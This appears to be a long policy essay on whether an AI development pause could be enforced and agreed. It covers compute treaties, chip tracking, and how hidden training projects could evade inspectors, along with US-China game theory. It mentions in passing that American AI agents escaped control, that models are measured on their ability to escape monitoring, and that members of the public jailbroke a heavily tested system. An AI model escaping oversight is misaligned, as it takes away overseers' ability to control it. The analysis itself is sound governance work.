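Matthew Barnett put the chance of a long halt at 10 to 50 percent in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, also written for the 2023 debate. He meant laws that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. Governments might ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when a three-month moratorium became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or they might write safety rules too strict for anyone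 to satisfy.

Barnett expected officials to keep extending a pause because nobody could prove that an AI system was not hiding its intentions. The overhang would make them even more reluctant to end it, since each extra year would increase the jump they feared. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge are also unlikely to be very old or very ill, so they have less to gain from AI's medical benefits arriving soon.

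Keeping a halt in place would become harder as training became cheaper. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years, and that better methods halve the compute needed about every nine months. The second figure comes from image recognition and is very uncertain. Over ten years, with prices halving every two and a half years, the cost of training a given model would fall by a factor of

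2^(10/2.5) × 2^(10/0.75) ≈ 16 × 10,000 = 160,000.

A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $600. Governments would have to watch ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. Barnett concluded that a halt of more than a few decades might require a global police state. The entrepreneur Max Hodak raised a similar objection to a ban on AI training, which he said would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

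This calculation assumes that research continues at full speed, which is unlikely if the law forbids it. For the first few years, governments would mainly have to watch large data centers. A reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism. This comparison holds only while dangerous training needs a large site. The surveillance objection is therefore weak against a halt of a few years but strong against one lasting generations.

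Barnett's two fears also partly conflict. If only a global police state could maintain a halt, most halts would collapse long before they became permanent. Unless governments built that police state, the main risk would then be a secret project or a sudden jump.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would never restart after a halt. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies that investors might leave and be hard to win back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". But past AI winters ended, and later generations could lift a ban, while human extinction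 would be permanent.

A police state might also be hard to undo. Barnett noted that East and West Germans still differ in their political attitudes, decades after reunification. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the arguments for catastrophe had little to do with how real AI systems behaved, citing GPT-4's good conduct. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that part of his case.

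### Bostrom's list and its critics

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. As well as the problems above, he warns that:

- A pause could cause a recession, and people who expected less from the future might fight harder over what there was.
- Without more advanced AI, people might remain exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to others that AI could help prevent.
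- By drawing attention to AI's strategic value, campaigners could intensify the race between countries.
- Some campaigners might become violent, while AI companies closed ranks and pushed safety researchers aside.

The same reader called most of these objections straw men. The reader argued that cheating, military exemptions and work moving abroad would be signs that a pause had failed, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. The reader added that the world prospered before advanced AI, and that companies already play down the risks even without a pause. The reader conceded that a pause in 2023 might have come too early.

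The replies about prosperity and company behavior are reasonable, but calling the other problems failures does not make them less likely. Campaigners who ask for a complete worldwide halt may get a weak national one, so they have to consider whether that would be better than nothing. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also says that an unsuccessful campaign might still help by increasing funding for safety research.

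### Which objections apply to strict regulation?

| Objection | Does it apply to strict regulation? |
|---|---|
| Safety research needs stronger models | Only if the regulator blocks training for long periods or makes safety experiments hard to approve |
| Compute overhang | Partly. If rules apply only at release, increasingly powerful models could accumulate inside companies |
| Displacement | Yes, but less. A developer that moves abroad would still need approval to sell in the regulated market |
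| Pausing too early | Mostly not. Officials can tighten rules as evidence improves, though pointless early rules could discredit later ones |
| Permanence | Yes, if developers must prove something that nobody knows how to prove |

Barnett's example of the last problem is nuclear power in the United States. Building a new plant is legal, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

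Grace thinks people worry far too much about regulating AI too heavily, because the harm from that would be tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too lightly. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10 percent, she is right that regulating too lightly is the worse mistake. But heavy rules that fill engineers' time with paperwork, or drive training to a country with no rules, could slow useful products without making anyone safer.

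## Could a halt be enforced?

Governments could probably enforce a halt on the largest training runs for a year or two, because those runs need thousands of specialized chips in buildings that are hard to hide. After that, better methods would make the same training possible with fewer and fewer chips. A longer halt would also require stopping research, and people and ideas are much harder to monitor than hardware.

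### Why enforcement plans focus on chips

Very few companies can make AI chips, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a research paper in seconds. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly all new AI chips before anyone used them.

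Large data centers are also easy to notice. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 of them uses

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts,

or about as much as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

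*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that tracking chips from the factory onward seems to work better than hunting for undeclared data centers. This misses chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues want governments to find those too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

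### How inspectors would check

MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs worldwide, has the most detailed enforcement plan. Each country would first have to register, within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a limit that three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed. The register would list each cluster's location, its chips' serial numbers and the connections between them. Countries would update it every 90 days and would need approval to move any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could report a working chip as broken and use it elsewhere.

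The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A country could therefore build most of a new site in the 90 days between updates, so inspectors would also have to watch construction.

The next step is to monitor the listed chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud computing customers already do. To find undeclared chips, governments would examine sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and interview technicians who build data centers.

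Countries could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The draft requires approval from a council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only when its members agree. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, though each could still use spies and satellites to monitor the other.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, which is the hardest part. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and the treaty would forbid only the first. Inspectors could look for several kinds of evidence:

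- Power use, heat and network traffic can differ between training and serving customers.
- The operator would declare each job, and inspectors could run some of the jobs again to see whether the results matched.
- Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together usually have to exchange much more data than chips that serve customers.

If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

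Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would read the code, examine the data and check that the developer was using only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

Governments would enforce the research ban mainly by watching people. They would interview researchers, gather intelligence, and protect and reward whistleblowers. A private company would find it hard to keep a project secret, since any of its engineers could report it. Whistleblowers offer less protection against a state project, because a government could choose loyal staff, classify the work and threaten anyone who talked.

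A country that cheated would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and other countries could then take stronger measures to disrupt its project. Finke describes a more favorable arrangement, in which countries would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them could stop development by withholding its key. Without such a system, he expects fear of a bad reputation to be the main reason for a great power to comply.

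| Part of the system | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Control over chip sales | Partly. The United States restricts exports, but no international body tracks every AI chip |
| Methods for finding large data centers | Yes |
| International register and inspectors | No. Governments would have to create both |
| Cameras, seals and power meters | Yes. Nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras |
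| Checks on what chips are doing | Partly, with inspectors at the site. Nobody has tried them on a large scale between rival countries |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly. California protects some AI employees, but no treaty does |
| Sanctions | Yes, but countries have not agreed when to use them over AI |

Monitoring devices inside the chips would reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready within months. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. They think engineers would need another one to two years to add the working technology to existing chips. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore probably depend on on-site inspectors until at least 2030.

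### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

A cap on training compute does not stop AI from improving, as Finke points out, because developers can still find better data and methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

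after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A cap at 10^25 would hold that capability back for only about 1.3 years. In general,

years of delay = log(operations needed now / cap) / log(yearly gain).

The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today. Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, and the lowest rate only illustrates what a research ban might achieve.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay from a cap at 10^25 | Delay from a cap at 10^24 |
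|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

Slowing research adds more time than lowering the cap. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the cap tenfold adds another 1.3 years, while slowing progress to 1.5 times a year adds more than four years. A research ban is the most intrusive part of MIRI's draft, but the rest would soon stop working without it.

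Officials could also lower the cap every year, but the clusters they had to watch would shrink at the same rate. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in two years. This is faster than the five years in the earlier rough estimate because it assumes busier chips and less precise arithmetic, which they perform about twice as fast. After three years of sixfold gains, today's 10^26 capability would need

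10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations,

and the 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone keep could do that in less than a year. The trend may not hold for that long, and a small cluster might not have enough memory for the job. But Scher and colleagues expect that unrestricted research would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those.

Progress may already be faster than these estimates. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

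This does not mean that efficiency is now growing seven times faster, because a bigger training run also lowers the loss, and measured capabilities did not speed up as much. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and caught up by using two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If that is right, the jump was partly a one-time gain and a small example of the compute overhang that critics of a halt fear.

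### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute thresholds

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do.

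California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the year's Claude models would fall outside their rules for individual frontier models. Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would start at the same threshold, and officials could only raise it, so it would also exclude most models from one of the leading companies.

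Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would probably cover more of them. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that this was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that the rules could burden small developers and help richer laboratories. By Kaplan's figure, the gap is less than tenfold for most Claude models.

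Sacks's concern will become more serious, though, if officials keep lowering the threshold as methods improve, because more small developers will cross it. Anthropic's plan partly avoids this by exempting companies with low AI revenue and research spending, but that exemption becomes more dangerous as training gets cheaper.

The disclosure also worries people who want an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls it "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan would publish new training methods, on the assumption that inspectors were already watching every cluster large enough to use them. One reply suggests that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Another points out that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that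 Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 operations.

The second reply is right that a figure for most models does not show how much compute the most dangerous ones need. But a law based on the assumption that a frontier model must exceed 10^26 is already out of date.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss instead of compute. Loss reflects improvements in methods, but not the later stage of training in which models practice solving problems. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more of the later training, creating new risks for alignment.

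Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how much of the company's AI development the model does. These are closer to what regulators care about, but evaluators can measure them only after at least some training, which is too late to keep a dangerous model from being built. Compute is still the best quantity for deciding whether a training run may start, as long as officials can change the limit quickly.

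### How a secret project could avoid detection

The estimate from Scher and colleagues also gives the number of chips a secret project would need. If 16 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in two years, 32 can perform them in one year.

| Operations in one year | H100 chips needed | Could governments find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | Probably not from its size or power use |
| 10^25 | 320 | Doubtful |
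| 10^26 | 3,200 | Possibly |
| 10^27 | 32,000 | Very likely |

A real project would need more chips than this, because researchers run many experiments before the main training run. It would also need methods as good as Anthropic's to get the same results from 10^26 operations, so protecting research secrets would help enforcement. Governments are good at finding sites with tens of thousands of chips, but Kaplan's disclosure means that a company with leading methods may need far fewer.

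**Smuggling.** The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have tried to evade the rules through companies in other countries. The treaty would make this harder by requiring each chip to be tracked from the factory to a declared site. But a secret project would need only a tiny share of the supply. If factories made 5 million AI chips a year, diverting 320 would mean taking about one in 16,000, so inspectors would need very accurate records to notice.

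**Training at many sites.** Twenty groups of 16 chips would also provide 320, and each group would be small enough to stay off the register. The chips would have to keep sharing their results, which is slow over ordinary internet connections, but researchers have already trained smaller models this way. MIRI's draft treats groups that work on one job as a single cluster and limits their total memory. Such a project would be illegal, but inspectors might learn of it only from a whistleblower or a suspicious pattern of sales.

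**Open weights.** A model's weights are its trained parameters, and once developers have published them, a halt cannot recall them. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many with published weights. Their proposed treaty would let people keep using these models but forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

This limit may be the easiest to break. Sixteen chips could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks without appearing on any register. A halt that began before developers published stronger weights could prevent their release, which would leave less to misuse.

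**China's chips.** Monitoring TSMC and its suppliers would not be enough if China could make all the AI chips it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. If China joined the treaty, inspectors would monitor its factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If it did not join, export controls could slow its chip industry but would not show how Chinese companies used their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that highly capable AI might help someone build an alternative supply chain.

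Each of these routes is more useful for a small project than a large one. Smuggling 320 chips is much easier than smuggling 32,000, and coordinating 20 hidden sites is easier than coordinating 2,000. Evasion is therefore a modest problem as long as dangerous models need huge training runs, but it would become a serious one once a few years of better methods had made smaller runs sufficient.

### Is a complete stop simpler to police?

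A ban has one clear advantage over strict regulation, because an inspector only has to show that a training run exceeded the limit. Under strict regulation, a regulator has to judge whether a particular model is safe, and current tests cannot establish that for the most capable models.

Even light supervision takes a lot of work. California's SB 53 leaves safety practices to the companies, but public bodies still have to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that the state still needs stronger evaluators and a way to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials also have to decide how detailed the companies' safety plans should be and which incident reports to review first. A ban on new training would avoid many of these decisions.

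But a worldwide halt would cover far more people than regulation would. A regulator mainly deals with a few large developers, which have a reason to come forward because they want to sell their models. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would have to find every cluster of more than 16 chips, including those at universities and ordinary businesses, and also watch researchers. People who wanted to continue would have no legal way to do so, and the most determined would hide.

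Mistakes would also matter more under a halt than under regulation. A regulator who missed one small developer might still prevent most of the harm from AI. If advocates of a halt are right that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, one missed project could defeat the whole agreement. A regulator would face the same risk if models are that dangerous, but a system that claims to prevent superintelligence anywhere has to meet a higher standard.

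Most proposed halts would leave existing models in use, so an inspector would have to tell whether a data center was serving customers or training a new model. This is getting harder because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training software rewards the successful ones. Much of the computing power goes into making the attempts, which can look a lot like answering customers' questions.

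Switching off every AI chip would remove this difficulty, since inspectors can fairly easily check that a data center is using no power. Destroying the chips and the factories would go further. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Even a ban on making AI chips would require inspectors to check that factories made only other kinds.

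A halt is easier to enforce than regulation only if it is much stricter or much narrower than most advocates want. A six-month ban on large training runs at the leading American companies would be fairly simple to enforce, because auditors would know where to look and would not have to judge whether any model was safe. A worldwide halt that left existing models running would be harder to enforce than regulation, at least at first.

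Strict regulation could become harder to enforce over time. It lets researchers keep finding better methods, so each year an unlicensed developer would need fewer chips to train a dangerous model. Regulators might eventually have to track small clusters and watch researchers too. A halt that stopped most research would require both from the start, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model would fall more slowly.

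## Would rival countries stop too?

Inspectors could verify a halt only if governments had agreed to one, and many people doubt that China would. They argue that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a huge military and economic advantage. Rivals want that advantage too, so if one country stopped, another would build the same dangerous machine, and the country that stopped would lose its lead without making anyone safer.

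James Pethokoukis used this argument against the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. He wrote that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Even Amodei warned, in his essay calling for a slowdown, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

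The race argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will benefit from it. If that country might lose control of it, finishing first could be as bad as finishing second. Each government's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher is better. Both countries do fairly well if both stop, because a race is expensive and could lead to war.

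| | Country B stops | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A stops | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Country A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If country B stops, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

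Now suppose that any race, whether one country takes part or both, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that leaves each country with −10. A country that races alone can expect

4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 4 − 14p,

which is less than 3 if p is above 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above that level, each country would rather stop as long as the other does.

Stopping still makes no sense if the other country is racing. A country that stops alone has an expected payoff of −10p, while one that joins the race can expect 1 − 11p, which is higher for any p below 1. Joining adds no risk because the rival has already put both countries in danger.

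Above 7 percent, then, both countries might stop or both might race, and neither would want to change course alone. Each should stop only if it thinks the probability that the other will stop is higher than

(1 − p) / 13p.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Confidence in the other country needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 69% |
| 15% | 44% |
| 25% | 23% |

Each government acts on its own estimate of p. If American officials put p at 25 percent and Chinese officials put it at 3 percent, China would race regardless of what the United States did, and the Americans would then have no reason to stop.

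Inspections could make up for that. Suppose that a cheat has a probability d of being caught early enough for the other country to start racing again, which leaves both with 1. Even if p is zero, cheating is then worth only

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than 3 once d is above one third. Two governments that saw no danger in AI could therefore still keep an agreement, provided that they trusted the inspectors and thought the race itself was a waste.

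The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If racing alone were worth 13 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 7 to 43 percent. The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added an independent risk p, a country would do better to stop, even if its rival kept racing, once p was above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

### When would a moratorium be in a country's interest?

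Roussel and colleagues have built a more detailed game of this kind. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence. In their model, a country that wins safely gets 1, one that loses safely gets 1 − W, and each country loses C if control is lost. W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if W equals 1.

A country that races is more likely to win, but if it does win there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control. The authors base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, so it summarizes opinions about a technology nobody has built. A country will join a moratorium if

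C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1,

where R is its rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy, and σ (sigma) measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The table applies the formulas from the paper to five cases. A threshold of 2 means that the country would stop if it thought losing control was more than twice as bad as winning was good.

| Case | Leader joins a moratorium if C is above | Follower joins if C is above | Leader stops even if the follower races if C is above |
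|---|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but the leader has a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| The same as the first, but the leader has an 88% chance of winning | Any value | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Moratoriums are easier when winning matters less and when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. A large lead makes the leader more willing to stop, but the follower needs a greater fear of disaster before it will stop too. With such a lead, if both countries put C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader stops and the follower races to overtake it.

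Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put C well above 3.6, while an official who expected only a costly but temporary failure might put it below 1. Under this model, the argument is therefore about what countries think they would lose rather than whether they are selfish.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Each country moves only once, and the race ends when one wins. Governments cannot choose a middle course, such as developing AI more carefully, and the model leaves out elections and rivalries within governments. The researchers expect that more countries in the race would leave less room for a moratorium, while uncertainty about who was ahead would leave more.

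The model also allows a country that pauses to win, without any risk. Between equal countries with σ at 0.1, a pausing country beats a racing one 18 percent of the time. That describes very careful development better than a halt. If a country that stopped had no chance of winning, racing would always be the better reply to a racing rival, as in the simpler game, and the last column of the table would no longer apply.

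Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries set up. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the American government thinks today. The two governments' statements and actions since September 2026 are better evidence.

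### How large is the American lead?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. On its capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

If the United States stopped and China continued at the same speed, an average lead would last seven months. If the United States only halved its speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 14 months. Both figures are probably too low, since an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too.

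Some of that lead also depends on computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A short pause would not remove that advantage.

A lead in AI does not protect a country from models that are already dangerous. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models with published parameters were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. One open model, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

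### What have China and the United States agreed?

China's first response to the September calls for a slowdown was hostile. Two days after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also asked for continued limits on chip sales to China, so the reply does not show that Beijing would reject a slowdown that treated both countries alike.

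Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The American version of the agreement refers to "SI incidents" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

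In October, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

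Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement.

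Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The dispute over chips and export controls continued after the summit, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

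None of these agreements limits how capable either country's models may become. The incident channel cannot show whether a laboratory has stopped training, so it does little to build the confidence the game requires. It could still change each government's view of the danger. If Chinese officials learned in detail how American agents had escaped, they might raise their estimate of p, and American officials might do the same after learning about Chinese incidents. Testing methods that both sides accepted would also help, because each could then check the other's claims about risk.

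### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Wider agreements have required even less. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

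The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so it cannot settle the race between the two leading countries. It may still give its signers some practice at sharing warnings, and the companies that signed are under more pressure to accept outside testing than those that did not.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He cannot impose such a framework on them.

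China has said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China will also keep talking directly to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The Trump administration has rejected centralized international control of AI. So an agreement that starts between Washington and Beijing and later goes to the UN for wider approval seems more likely than one that starts at the UN. A year would be very little time to negotiate binding limits, but it might be enough to agree on incident reports and common tests.

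### Slow down, stop first or wait?

Amodei's plan for the United States to slow down only as much as its lead allows doesn't need China's consent to begin. The limits he wants on chip sales could prolong that lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to see American talk of safety as a way to hold China back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country further behind also needs more persuading to stop.

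Lifland would instead pause first and then negotiate. Chinese officials would have some reason to take the pause seriously, because American companies would lose money and part of their lead. The pause would be even more convincing if Chinese inspectors could confirm that those companies had stopped training.

The main risk of pausing first is that China carries on. A three-month pause would use up almost half of the United States' average lead, or three quarters of the smallest lead Epoch AI has measured. The United States could probably pause once and stay ahead, particularly with its advantage in chips, but it could not do so many times.

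Others would refuse any limit until rivals were bound by the same one. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails comes close to this view. Refusing protects a country from being the only one to stop, which is the worst result in the game if there is no catastrophe. But if each government waits for the other, both race, even when each would prefer that both stopped.

Waiting for a rival country to stop makes sense only if the United States also offers a way to stop together. It could propose a treaty that would take effect once both countries had signed it and let inspectors in. Neither would have to stop first, though each would still have to worry about the other cheating afterward. An administration that refused limits and made no such offer would be choosing to race.

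A short slowdown at home could accompany an offer of this kind. The slowdown would give the offer some credibility without risking the whole lead if China refused.

### How would an agreement end?

Governments may refuse to sign a treaty if they cannot see how it would end. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most specify only how a dissatisfied country may leave.

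Finke considers a treaty between NATO members and China that caps training compute. The parties would raise the cap in steps, and a condition would have to be met before each increase. He judges the possible conditions by how well they reflect the real danger, how easily everyone can see that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. The table gives his ratings.

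| What would loosen or end the limits | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
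| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is simple, but companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without incidents would prove little, since the treaty would have kept the most dangerous models from existing. Somebody who wanted the limits to continue could also deliberately cause an incident. Any country that a joint project depended on might be able to keep the treaty in force forever.

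Progress in safety research is the condition for relaxing a treaty that comes closest to what people care about, but somebody has to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours without anyone getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had relaxed a treaty after the first result, they would have acted too early.

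Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty during which a new organization would work out the exact conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or let it end.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because it is the shortest time in which a frontier data center has been built so far. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, the members would have time to respond before it could use them.

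Under this plan, a government that expected to win a race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. MIRI's draft avoids that problem by staying in force until experts agree that alignment works, but a government that feared a permanent ban would be less willing to sign it. One compromise would be to keep the existing cap after five years unless the parties agreed to raise it, while letting any country leave with notice. A country that wanted to race would then have to announce that it was leaving, and the others would have four months to prepare.

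## Have halts on other technologies held?

Scientists and governments have halted work on other technologies, and some of those halts have lasted for decades. They lasted mostly where the participants gave up little by stopping or where others could easily detect cheating. Participants in an AI halt would give up a lot, and cheating is becoming harder to detect.

| Case | Who stopped | What they stopped | How anyone checked | What ended it | Cost |
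|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists worldwide, voluntarily | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | No formal checks | Graded safety rules | About seven months' delay to those experiments |
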